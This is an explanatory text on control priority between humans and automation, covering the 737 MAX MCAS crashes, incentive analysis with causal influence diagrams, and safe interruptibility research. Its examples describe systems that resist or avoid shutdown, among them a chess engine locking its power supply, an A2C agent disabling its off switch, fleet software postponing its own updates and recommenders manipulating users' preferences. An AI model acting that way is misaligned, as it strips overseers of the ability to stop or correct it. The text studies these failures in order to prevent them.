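The case for human priority is that people can know things the machine has no sensor for, can notice when a sensor is wrong, and bear the responsibility. US certification rules for large aircraft lean toward human priority. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, quotes a regulation on automatic systems that help control an aircraft. Pilots must be able to counter certain failures of these systems initially, without exceptional skill or strength, by switching off the system or moving the controls in the normal way. But giving humans priority also lets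 their mistakes take effect, such as pulling the nose up until the aircraft stalls.

Flight envelope protection gives computers priority over pilots to keep an aircraft within safe limits. On Airbus airliners with electronic flight controls, the computers normally limit how steeply the pilots can bank or pitch the aircraft and how close they can bring it to a stall, however far they move the stick. A pilot who has to climb away from a mountain can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly all the lift the wing can provide, without having to judge where the limit is. The limits are based on the assumption that hardly any pilot has a good reason to exceed them. But the computers need correct data to apply them, and after certain faults the aircraft drops some or all of the protections and gives the pilots more direct control. Boeing's electronically controlled airliners have softer limits,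 which pilots can exceed by applying more force.

Automatic emergency braking in cars assigns priority by situation. The driver is in charge until the computer calculates that a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. The car then brakes by itself, though in many cars the driver can still cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator hard or steering away. The machine thus gets priority only for the second or two when a human would be too slow. This works only if the car recognises the situation correctly, since a car that brakes for a harmless shadow on a motorway may cause a collision. People also have to know which rule applies at the moment, and this gets harder as the number of rules grows.

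The best rule depends on the function. A limit on what the operator can command makes sense where the machine measures the danger reliably and people seldom have a reason to exceed the limit. Human priority makes more sense where the sensors are fallible and a person has time to judge. Cars and aircraft therefore use both rules. When a driver brakes hard, an anti-lock system releases and reapplies the brake pressure even though the driver is still pressing the pedal, but the driver can override cruise control by pressing the brake pedal lightly.

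### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX mixed such rules in the control of a single surface, and two aircraft crashed after the automation repeatedly reversed the pilots' corrections. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional automation with no learned part. According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, the MAX's engines are larger than its predecessor's and sit higher and farther forward. This made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in some rare manoeuvres, such as the approach to a stall. Boeing therefore added MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS activated only in manual flight, with the wing flaps retracted and the angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing) above a threshold.

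KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, sets out the means that pilots had for countering a stabilizer movement:

- Trim switches on the control wheels moved the stabilizer electrically and overrode automatic commands. Using them stopped or reversed MCAS but also reset it, so if the measured angle was still too high after five seconds, MCAS pushed the nose down again.
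- Pulling the control column back normally interrupts any nose-down movement of the stabilizer. Boeing disabled this function while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to push the nose down at the very moment when a pilot was pulling it up.
- Two cutout switches removed the power from the stabilizer motor. After that, neither MCAS nor the trim switches could move the stabilizer, and the pilots had to turn a wheel by hand.

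The pilots therefore had priority through the trim switches, but only for five seconds at a time. MCAS had priority over the column in a situation that the software detected using only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. When that sensor failed, MCAS took priority over the column in ordinary flight, under a rule meant for an exceptional manoeuvre.

At its normal rate, MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.81 degrees in three seconds, so a full movement of 2.5 degrees took about nine. If the pilots reversed only part of a movement, the next one added to the remainder. The stabilizer could move only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected movements were enough to reach the limit. According to KNKT, the pilots could stop the movements from adding up by no longer using the trim switches, which would end the resets; by holding the switches until the aircraft was fully back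 in balance; or by using the cutout switches. Only a series of short corrections, which might seem a natural response, could make things steadily worse.

Boeing had originally limited each MCAS movement to 0.6 degrees but raised the limit during development. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would fully correct each movement. Boeing therefore classified unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". That classification did not require the more rigorous failure analyses, and it allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. Boeing thus justified the design partly by assuming that pilots could override it. KNKT estimates from the small MAX fleet's flying time that one such sensor failed about once in a million flight hours, which was acceptable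 for a major hazard but ten times too often for a hazardous one. The estimate rests on a single failure, and KNKT adds that the same sensor fails less often on other aircraft.

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air crew flew a MAX whose left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS activated 12 times, and the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to work out that the cutout switches would stop it. According to the NTSB, the captain then switched the power back on, but the problem returned almost immediately and he cut the power again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. The manuals did not mention MCAS, so the pilots had to find out by trial that something was moving the stabilizer.

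The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft. After the first two activations, they extended the flaps for almost two minutes. MCAS could not operate with the flaps extended, so the crew had in effect changed one of its inputs, although their manuals did not explain the connection. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS resumed and pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain countered these movements with the trim switches and then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The force on the control column rose to 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

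On March 10, 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 apparently did use the cutout switches, but the aircraft still crashed, killing all 157 people on board. They had only partly corrected MCAS's earlier nose-down movements, so the stabilizer stayed in a nose-down position after they cut the power, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. The switches had also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, which used the same motor as MCAS. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the power was back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

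KNKT writes that in such a case the software "continues to work against" the pilots. MCAS was a fixed rule that kept activating on false data. It had no objective that the pilots' commands threatened, and it could not learn from them. A system with simple logic can therefore fail the condition of non-resistance even when every switch that people might use against it works as designed.

Investigators also found causes outside the software. KNKT's nine contributing factors include an error in an earlier repair of the sensor, missing entries in the maintenance log and poor communication in the cockpit. *Uncommanded Inputs* (Werfelman, 2023) reports that Ethiopia's investigators named "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs from MCAS as the probable cause of the second crash. France's investigation bureau, BEA, and the NTSB objected that the Ethiopian report did not examine the crew's performance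 fully enough (BEA, *Safety Investigation into the Accident to the Boeing 737 Registered ET-AVJ*, 2023). Better-informed or better-coordinated crews might well have saved both aircraft, as the crew of October 28 saved theirs, but a design that depends on this gives people only nominal priority.

Boeing kept MCAS because the aircraft would not meet the regulations without it, but changed when and how far it could act. The software now compares both sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and the trim switches no longer reset it. It also stops early enough for the pilots to control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone, as Boeing stressed in its response to KNKT's report. A new monitor compares the commands of the two flight control computers and shuts off erroneous movements of the stabilizer.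 The FAA's review of these changes took more than 22 months and over 60,000 working hours, so reconfiguring a system can be slow even when programmers can read every line of its code. The FAA required, among other things, that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system.

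## Why a narrow system usually has no reason to resist

MCAS worked against the pilots without gaining anything by it. A system that learns or plans might also work against people because doing so raises its score, and it could then find ways around their interventions that no programmer wrote. Most narrow systems have no such reason. A system has a reason to work against an intervention only if three conditions hold together:

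- Relevance: the intervention changes how well the system scores on its objective.
- Leverage: the system's actions can change whether the intervention happens or how much effect it has.
- Discovery: training or planning can find the link between those actions and the intervention.

Each condition is necessary because training and planning favour an action only for its effect on the score. If an intervention makes no difference to the score, avoiding it gains nothing. If no available action makes the intervention less likely or less effective, the system has no way to avoid it. And if training and planning never compare an avoiding action with an ordinary one, any advantage of avoiding has no effect on what the system does. The claim that most narrow systems fail at least one condition is a judgement about how engineers usually build them, not the result of a survey.

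The robot that learned to stay indoors because people carried it in from the rain met all three conditions. It lost reward when people shut it down, its choice of work affected how often they did so, and it tried both kinds of work often enough for the averages to differ. If any one condition is missing, the robot doesn't learn to avoid shutdown. If the owner leaves the hours lost to rain out of the average, outdoor work averages 1 and sorting 0.6, so the robot goes outside. If people shut it down half the time wherever it works, outdoor work averages 0.5 and sorting 0.3, so it also goes outside. If it does all its learning in a dry month, it never encounters a shutdown.

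### A classifier, a chess engine and a route planner

An image classifier that sorts photographs of tiles into "cracked" and "intact" has no reason to resist being switched off. Training scores its labels against stored answers, and the score doesn't depend on whether somebody later switches the classifier off. Training also gives it no way to discover that a label can lead to a shutdown, because the stored photographs include no such case. Its labels can affect whether it stays on, since a factory manager will switch it off if it calls every tile cracked, but training never rewards a label for preventing that.

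A firm could train a narrow system to avoid correction without realising it. Suppose inspectors recheck only the tiles that a classifier labels "cracked", and the firm retrains the classifier so that inspectors overrule it as seldom as possible. Tiles labelled "intact" are not rechecked, so the records would contain fewer corrections for that label, and retraining would push the classifier towards it. Corrections would then become rarer because inspectors would see fewer of the classifier's mistakes.

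A chess engine mainly lacks leverage over whether it is switched off. Being switched off in the middle of a game may lose the game, but the engine can choose only among legal moves, and none of them prevents the shutdown. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) draws the same distinction between what would help a system and what it can control. An opponent's resignation would always help a chess program, even when the program has no way to bring it about. The engine's moves might still have a little influence on the user, who might close the program during a long, dull endgame. But the engine searches only through board positions, none of which represents a closed program, so it can't discover that influence.

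The third example is a route planner with short, separate tasks. It receives a start and a destination, finds the quickest route on the map, returns it and starts the next job from scratch. Its routes can affect what people do. For example, sending thirty robots down aisle four may cause a jam that makes the dispatcher close the aisle. But the closure comes after the planner has finished, and each job is scored only on its own travel time, so the closure is irrelevant to the objective when the planner chooses the route. If each job counts as one step of the discounted sum, the discount γ is 0 and later jobs don't count. If engineers instead trained the planner to minimise delays over a whole month, it might learn to keep robots away from places where dispatchers tend to stop them.

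Relevance is the easiest condition to meet by accident, because owners usually score a working machine on its output, such as deliveries per hour, and almost any stop reduces output. Such systems stay open to intervention mostly because leverage or discovery is missing.

### What a fixed policy can carry over

A policy that stops learning before deployment keeps whatever it learned in training, including any avoidance. If a firm copies the rain-avoiding robot's policy into a hundred robots and switches learning off, they will all stay indoors, even at a warehouse with a roofed yard.

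Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose finding out where such behaviour comes from by changing the consequences of a system's actions and checking whether its policy adapts. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips on ice and ends up on the side it didn't choose. A mouse that chooses right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If someone changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, a mouse that learns from repeated trials switches to going left, while a mouse with a fixed habit keeps going right and finds the cheese with probability 0.3.

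A deployed policy usually stays the same even if its actions start to affect the world differently. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy to such a change, so a fixed policy is generally not an agent by their definition. The training process is an agent, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. They treat a thermostat similarly. If somebody turns the heater into a cooler, the thermostat carries on as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. To predict whether a fixed policy will avoid interventions, engineers therefore need to know which interventions took place during training and how they affected the score.

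A policy can even learn to avoid detection without being rewarded for avoiding it. If it learns by imitating human drivers who slow down only near speed cameras, it will probably do the same, although its objective rewards only close imitation. The three conditions held for the drivers, and the policy copied their behavior.

Fixing the parameters still helps, because testers can then check how the same policy responds to many stops, and the policy will not learn new ways to avoid them between testing and use. This assurance is weaker for systems that plan. A chess engine with fixed parameters can still work out new plans in every game, so it can discover how to avoid an intervention while it is running if its model of the world includes that intervention.

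### Causal influence diagrams

The three-condition argument has a formal counterpart, in which an analyst looks for incentives in a diagram of the system. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defines a causal influence diagram as a set of nodes joined by arrows. Decision nodes stand for what the system chooses, utility nodes for what it tries to maximise, and chance nodes for everything else. An arrow means that the first node directly influences the second, and an arrow into a decision node means that the system has the information from the first node when it decides.

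Their example is a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat, with the aim of making her as fit as possible. The program cannot measure her physical activity directly and has to rely on a step count:

- physical activity → step count → recommended calories → fitness
- physical activity → fitness

The recommendation is the decision and fitness is the utility. No arrow leads from the recommendation back to her activity, so in this diagram the program cannot influence how much she exercises, even though exercise would make her fitter.

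Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. Informally, a system has one over a variable if influencing that variable is a means to a higher score. Formally, let U be the total utility, X the variable and s the information available to the system. Let X(d) be the value that X would have taken if the system had made some decision d, and U with X(d) the utility that would result if only X changed in this way. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some decision d gives

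E[ U with X(d) | s ] ≠ E[ U | s ]

In the rainy warehouse, the optimal policy is to sort boxes indoors, where nobody shuts the robot down, for an expected reward of 0.6. Suppose the robot stays indoors but people shut it down half the time, as often as they would if it went outside. If the robot earns nothing when it is shut down, its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. This differs from 0.6, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the shutdown. If the owner instead credits the robot with the reward it would have earned without the shutdown, both expected rewards are 0.6 and the incentive disappears.

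An analyst often doesn't need these numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path

decision → … → X → … → utility

that is, a chain of arrows that all point the same way and pass through X. If there is no such path, there is no incentive, whatever the probabilities and rewards. If there is one, some choice of probabilities and rewards would create the incentive, but the actual ones may not.

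The path from the decision to X represents leverage, and the path from X to the utility represents relevance. Discovery is not represented in the diagram, because the definition refers only to optimal policies. Carey and colleagues describe incentive analysis as an imperfect way to predict behaviour, assuming that a system is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. The analysis may therefore overstate the risk of resistance for a system that learns poorly or rarely experiences interventions.

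Langlois and Everitt partly account for discovery by diagramming the problem that a learning algorithm in effect solves, which may differ from the real situation. Some algorithms learn as though the system always carried out the action its policy chose, so their diagrams leave out the overrides. Others can learn to avoid overrides, for instance by disabling an off switch before anyone uses it.

### Incentives to respond

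Everitt and colleagues also define a response incentive, which concerns the opposite direction of influence, from the world to the system's decision. A system has a response incentive to a variable if, under every optimal policy, some change to the variable would change the decision. An analyst can check for one by deleting every arrow that brings the system information it cannot use to improve its score. A response incentive is possible if and only if a directed path from the variable to the decision remains.

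One example is an imaginary university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Gender has no effect on grades, so the analyst deletes the diagram's arrow from gender to the prediction. Race influences which school a student attends, and the school influences later grades, so the path from race through school to the prediction remains. An optimal predictor may therefore respond to race even though race is not one of its inputs.

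A response incentive to a person's race is a fairness problem, but designers may want a system to have a response incentive to its shutdown button. Suppose a warehouse robot's policy receives a signal when somebody presses the button, but the signal has no bearing on the robot's reward. The signal is then useless for choosing actions, so an optimal policy may ignore it, even though the robot has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.

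### A recommender that gains by changing its users

A system that ranks posts does a single narrow task, yet all three conditions can hold for it. Everitt and colleagues describe a recommender whose designers want it to suit each user's interests and collect clicks, but not to make users easier to predict by showing them polarising posts. Their diagram contains these paths:

- original opinions → model of the user's opinions → posts shown
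- original opinions → influenced opinions
- posts shown → influenced opinions → clicks
- posts shown → clicks

The choice of posts is the decision and clicks are the utility. The third line is a directed path from the decision through the user's influenced opinions to the utility, so the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. For example, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the recommender could gain clicks by showing posts that stir up strong feelings.

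This matters for intervention because users' opinions shape what they demand of the recommender. A user who thinks she spends too much time on an app may mute topics, switch off autoplay or delete her account. If the posts change her mind, she will no longer want to use these controls, even though they still work. Everitt and colleagues connect the example to computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that an advanced AI system would manipulate its human overseer to obtain reward. In their terms, such a system would have an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's behaviour.

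Carey and colleagues point out that the incentive depends on two facts: posts influence opinions, and the resulting opinions influence the objective. Designers can do little about the first, but they can change the objective. Both papers propose scoring the recommender by the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions:

- original opinions → model of original opinions → predicted clicks
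- posts shown → predicted clicks
- posts shown → influenced opinions

Predicted clicks are now the utility. The posts still influence the user's opinions, but no arrow leads from those opinions to the utility, so the recommender no longer has an incentive to change them. It still has an incentive to choose posts that the user would have wanted in the first place.

A reader's comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), an online critique of this proposal, includes an example that makes it easy to calculate the effect. A recommender suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves at the first one she doesn't click. She clicks each post about cats with a probability of 50 percent. She clicks a first post about pandas with a probability of only 40 percent, but once she has read it, she clicks every further panda post. The expected numbers of clicks are:

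| Five posts about | Actual clicks | Clicks predicted from original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.5 + 0.5² + … + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pandas | 0.4 × 5 = 2 | 0.4 + 0.4² + … + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.66 |

A recommender that maximises actual clicks shows pandas and turns the user into a panda enthusiast, while one that maximises predicted clicks shows cats. The platform gets about half as many clicks when the recommender maximises predicted clicks, which may be one reason for a company not to adopt that objective.

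### Objections to the new objective

The proposal works only if earlier posts don't influence the prediction. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive on its own. Kenton and colleagues observe that in practice such models usually learn from past user data. If past posts changed people's opinions, the data reflect those changes, and so do the predictions. The recommender would then adapt to how people's opinions change, which is the behaviour the new objective was supposed to remove. The diagram looks the same in both cases, so an analyst must also know how the engineers trained the click model. According to the comment with the pandas, learning from only one post per user would work, but would leave far less training data and might make the recommendations much worse.

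Armstrong and Gorman illustrate a different problem with a mobile game that matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive sword. The newcomer loses, credits the sword for the opponent's win and buys one. If the designers then score the matching program by the purchases predicted from the newcomer's original ranking of the swords, the new objective still takes into account what the match teaches the newcomer about the game. If players' knowledge and rankings tend to change together, the program can learn to act as though it were manipulating the rankings. In a reply below the critique, the framework's developers agreed that a system without a control incentive may still influence a variable as a side effect. They had added "instrumental" to the term to make this clearer.

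A simulation supports this concession. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) trained populations of small recommenders on 10 types of user and 10 types of article. They assumed that users become more interested in whatever they see. With the ordinary objective, users' preferences drifted steadily from where they began. When the recommenders got no credit for clicks gained by changing preferences, the drift slowed with no meaningful loss of accuracy. It did not stop, though, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

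Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the thing it might influence is "stable", meaning that actions without a harmful purpose are unlikely to damage it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Users' preferences in the simulation were not stable, because the researchers had designed them to drift, so the result is little evidence of how easily real people change their minds.

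Short, separate tasks do not solve the problem either. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) reports that recommenders trained for long-term results will have incentives to manipulate users' preferences, but that even short-sighted ones can shift preferences in systematic and undesirable ways. However, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) write in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that it is generally unclear how much problematic behaviour on sites such as YouTube comes from the algorithm and how much from users' existing preferences. The recommender example therefore shows that a narrow system can have a reason to influence the people who are supposed to steer it, but not that any particular platform's system does so.

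### Adding one move to a chess engine

Suppose an engineer adds a move called "lock the power supply" to a chess engine's list of moves. The move uses up a turn and leaves the pieces where they are. The engine is as narrow as before, but it can now prevent anyone from switching it off until the game ends.

Whether it uses the new move depends on the other two conditions. Suppose a stop counts as a lost game and the engine's model includes the chance of one. The engine has a 90 percent chance of winning if nobody interrupts it, and there is a 20 percent chance that somebody will. Without the lock, it wins with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Locking the supply wastes a turn and lowers its chance in an uninterrupted game to 85 percent, but 0.85 is still more than 0.72, so the engine locks the supply. In general, locking pays if

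p > (w − v) / w

where p is the probability of a stop, w the chance of winning an uninterrupted game without the lock, and v the chance with it. Here the threshold is 0.05/0.9, or about 6 percent. The engine needs no desire to survive, only an objective that counts stopped games as losses.

The engineer could remove relevance by leaving interrupted games out of the score. The comparison is then between 0.9 without the lock and 0.85 with it, so the engine does not lock the supply. She could also remove discovery by restricting the engine's model to the board, so that the lock appears only as a wasted turn.

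Even then, the engine would sometimes lock the supply. In some endgames, every legal move makes a player's position worse, so the player would gain by passing. Chess players call this zugzwang. Locking the supply moves no pieces, so an engine in zugzwang would choose it as a way to pass. This would prevent people from stopping the engine even though the engine had no reason to prevent them, just as a recommender can shift opinions without any incentive to.

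Few engineers would give a chess engine control over its power supply, but giving a system similar control can look sensible elsewhere. Suppose a warehouse lets its fleet software schedule the robots' maintenance, so that it falls in quiet hours, and scores the software on deliveries per week. Each software update takes robots out of service for an hour. If the software learns from past weeks, it may learn to postpone updates because doing so raises its score. The warehouse will then have trained it to delay its own reconfiguration, even though its task is still to move boxes.

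### Indifference and good responses

A system with no reason to resist an intervention may also have no reason to help with it. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes them in. An agent that gets no credit for moving the person takes the long route. But if the person falls into the river for some other reason, that agent takes the short route past them, because nothing in its objective rewards rescuing anyone.

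A robot that is indifferent to its stop button would likewise not disable the button, but it would not report a broken cable either, and the 2015 definition of corrigibility requires it to do so. Langlois and Everitt find that algorithms that ignore overrides also fail to detect and avoid damage to the system itself. For example, if a robot's wheel jams whenever it crosses a certain ramp, the jam changes its actions just as an override does, so such an algorithm may keep sending it over the ramp.

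A robot's indifference to being stopped does no harm if people can turn it off with a power switch. But if the dispatcher's command reaches the policy only as an input, engineers have to train the policy to respond to it. For example, they can penalise the robot for every metre it travels after a stop signal, as long as the robot cannot reduce the penalty by preventing the signal.

### Openness by inability

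A chess engine cannot interfere with its plug because it has no move that reaches it. Critics could object that this kind of openness is only an inability, and that the protection disappears when somebody adds such a move. The inability is still worth having if designers check it after every change. For many narrow systems this is a convincing answer, because engineers can list the outputs, read the objective and find out what happened during training, even though the reasons behind a learned policy's choices may be very hard to recover. Everitt and colleagues note that analysts can draw conclusions from a causal diagram without knowing the exact probabilities, and that the causal relationships in it often follow directly from design choices.

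The check also takes little effort. After each change, engineers would ask whether the system has gained a new output or connection, whether its score now covers a longer period or something that people's interventions affect, and whether it has begun to learn from records of those interventions. A yes to any of these questions is a reason to test the system again before returning it to use, though it does not prove that the system will resist. Engineers who asked these questions would have caught the lock, the month-long route planner, the retrained tile classifier and the maintenance calendar in the examples above.

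The check depends on an accurate diagram, and Kenton and colleagues give an example of a plausible diagram that leads to the wrong answer. In a common reinforcement learning design, one component, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will bring. If an analyst treats only the critic as a decision-maker, the diagram implies that the system has no incentive to influence its reward, although the system as a whole learns to obtain reward. Treating the two components as a single decision-maker gives the right answer. Everitt and colleagues add that their criteria cannot compare the strength of different incentives and that causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in diagrams.

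Correlated variables are another weakness. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if the system has an incentive on another that tends to change with it. Fleet software may have no access to the dispatcher's stop command but still control the robots' radio channels. If its score rewards keeping those channels free, the software could delay the command as effectively as if it had blocked it directly. Engineers have more of these connections to find in a system with more outputs.

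Some changes also happen without the original designers' knowledge. A warehouse technician who links the fleet software to the maintenance calendar may not think of it as a change to an AI system, and the manufacturer may never hear of it. Whoever makes the connection would have to do the check, and would need to know which connections the manufacturer was relying on the system not to have.

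## How learning under human intervention changes a system's behaviour

A system that keeps learning while people stop or steer it may learn to avoid these interventions, or to provoke them. Most of the theory on this problem dates from 2016 to 2021 and rests on proofs and on toy worlds of a few squares, in which researchers could trace exactly how an intervention affects what a system learns.

### Two ways to learn from an interruption

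Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), each giving the total discounted reward to expect after action a in situation s. After every step, the algorithm moves the estimate for the action just taken a little closer to

r + γ × (estimated value of the next situation)

where r is the reward for that step. The system mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries a random one in case it turns out better.

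Two long-established algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ only in how they value the next situation. Q-learning uses the highest estimate among the actions available there, while Sarsa uses the estimate for the action the system actually takes, even if a person imposed it.

Orseau and Armstrong use a tiny example in one of their proofs, which is easiest to picture as two rooms. In room 1, a robot can stay for a reward of 0.9 per step or move to room 2 for a reward of 1. In room 2, it earns 1 for every step it stays and nothing for going back. The discount γ is 0.5, so if nobody intervenes, moving to room 2 and staying there is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, while staying in room 1 for good is worth 1.8. Now suppose that at each step in room 2 there is a 50 percent chance that a person sends the robot back. After enough practice, the estimates for room 1 are:

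| Algorithm | Moving to room 2 | Staying in room 1 | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2 | 1.9 | Moves |
| Sarsa | 1.63 | 1.8 | Stays |

Q-learning arrives at the same estimates as it would without the person, because when she sends the robot back, the algorithm updates only its estimate for going back, which was never the best action in room 2. (The 1.9 is the value of staying for one step and moving afterwards.) Sarsa's estimate for moving takes into account every time she sends the robot back, so the robot settles in room 1, where nobody interrupts it.

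### A definition of safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong's formal definition starts from a rule for mixing two policies. In situation s, an interruptible system takes action a with probability

θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

Here π is the system's own policy and π_INT is the rule that takes over. I(s) is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, for instance because somebody has pressed the button, and θ is a cap on how often the system complies. The policy π is safely interruptible if, whatever I and π_INT people choose, θ can rise towards 1 in such a way that

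V(best policy) − V(π) → 0

as learning continues. Both values assume that nobody will interrupt the system again. Both also start from the situations into which past interruptions have led it, so the definition does not count it against a robot that somebody once steered it into a corner. In a weaker version, only the average of the gap over time has to vanish.

Q-learning meets this definition. Sarsa meets it only after a small change, which makes the algorithm value the next situation during an interruption by an action drawn from the system's own policy, not by the action the person imposed. The proofs assume a finite number of situations that the system can visit again and again. Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weaker version for an idealised agent that no real computer could run but that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. Great learning ability therefore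 does not by itself make a system resist interruption.

If a person interrupts a robot every time it approaches the loading dock, the robot never learns what the dock is worth. The proofs therefore cap the probability that an interruption takes effect at a value θ below 1. One schedule that works is θ = 1 − 1/log t, where t is the number of steps so far. After a million steps, about 7 percent of interruption signals would still have no effect, which would be unacceptable in an emergency stop. Orseau and Armstrong leave open how much faster θ could rise. Engineers can avoid the problem by adding the interruption mechanism after training, when the policy no longer needs to explore.

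The definition is also unsuitable for planned interruptions. If a warehouse shuts its robots down at 2:00 every night, a robot that behaves as though it will never be interrupted may be holding a crate over a conveyor at 1:59. People would want it to put the crate down in time without trying to prevent the shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this may need a completely different solution.

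### The off-switch gridworld

A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presented a set of small test worlds laid out like chessboards, one of which tests safe interruptibility. A robot has to cross a warehouse to a goal square, which earns it 50 points and ends the episode. It loses 1 point with every step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The direct route leads through a narrow corridor where people often switch the robot off so that it doesn't run into workers. When the robot enters a certain square there, it has a 50 percent chance of being held on it until the episode ends. A detour leads over a button that disables the off switch.

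Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour 14. The average scores are then

direct route: 0.5 × (50 − 8) + 0.5 × (−100) = −29

detour over the button: 50 − 14 = 36

An algorithm that maximises the average score will therefore disable the switch. It would do so even if people used the switch much less often, because with these route lengths the detour raises the average score whenever the chance of a stop exceeds about 4 percent.

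Leike and colleagues judge the robot by its score in the episodes without an interruption, which the learning algorithm never receives. The direct route earns 42 by this measure and the detour earns 36, so the robot should take the direct route even though somebody may stop it on the way. They call the measure an imperfect approximation of safe interruptibility, because it can fail if the robot has advance information about whether somebody will interrupt it.

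A2C and Rainbow, two algorithms that were recent at the time, each trained for a million steps. A2C learned to press the button that disabled its off switch. As the theory predicted, Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning, did not. In the actual grid, pressing the button made a difference of only 4 points in the plotted results, so anyone who looked only at the scores could easily have missed what A2C was doing.

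### Overriding an action or holding the robot in place

When the interruption took effect, the mechanism replaced the robot's chosen move, "left", with "up", which led into a wall. Rainbow passed the test only after Leike and colleagues made a small change to the program so that Rainbow learned from the move carried out, not the one it had proposed.

The robot stands still either way, but the two records teach different things. If the record contains "up", the algorithm learns that moving up in the corridor gets the robot nowhere, which is true and harmless. Its estimate for "left" comes only from the episodes in which the robot really moved left and reached the goal. If the record contains "left", the algorithm learns that moving left often leaves the robot stuck for the rest of the episode. With the interruption square halfway along the 8-step route, going left from there would be worth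 50 − 4 = 46 points by the "up" record. By the "left" record it would be worth

0.5 × 46 + 0.5 × (−96) = −25

and the detour over the button would look attractive again. Physically holding a robot has the same effect as the "left" record, because the robot's own action stays the same and its surroundings seem to have stopped responding.

A robot can also learn to seek interventions of this kind. Suppose an operator picks up any robot that gets stuck behind a shelf and carries it to the packing table, where it collects its delivery reward sooner than if it had driven there. Carrying is not one of the robot's actions, so even Q-learning treats being carried as a result of being stuck behind a shelf, and the robot may learn to get stuck.

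An engineer who wants a robot to stay indifferent to overrides has to check which actions the training log records. If the log records the policy's proposed actions when the motors received different commands, an algorithm that is safe in theory can learn to avoid the people who override it.

### Four objectives that respond differently

Langlois and Everitt extended this analysis in 2021 to any change to a system's actions. Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible situations and actions, the probability of each next situation, the rewards and the discount factor. A modified-action Markov decision process adds the function P(a | π, s), which gives the probability that a system with policy π carries out action a in situation s. This probability can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor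 who inspects the policy before letting the system act.

Three of the objectives that Langlois and Everitt compare use the equation

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

where R is the reward, s′ the next situation and a′ the next action. They differ in where a′ comes from. The last objective does without the equation and simply compares whole policies by the total reward they collect.

| Objective | Next action a′ | Algorithm tested | Effect of overrides on the learned policy |
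|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | The best one available | Q-learning | None |
| Virtual policy value | The one the policy would choose | Virtual Sarsa | None |
| Empirical policy value | The one carried out, overrides included | Empirical Sarsa | May favour situations with fewer overrides |
| Reward maximisation | Not used | An evolution strategy | May favour such situations, and may also shape the policy so that it triggers fewer overrides |

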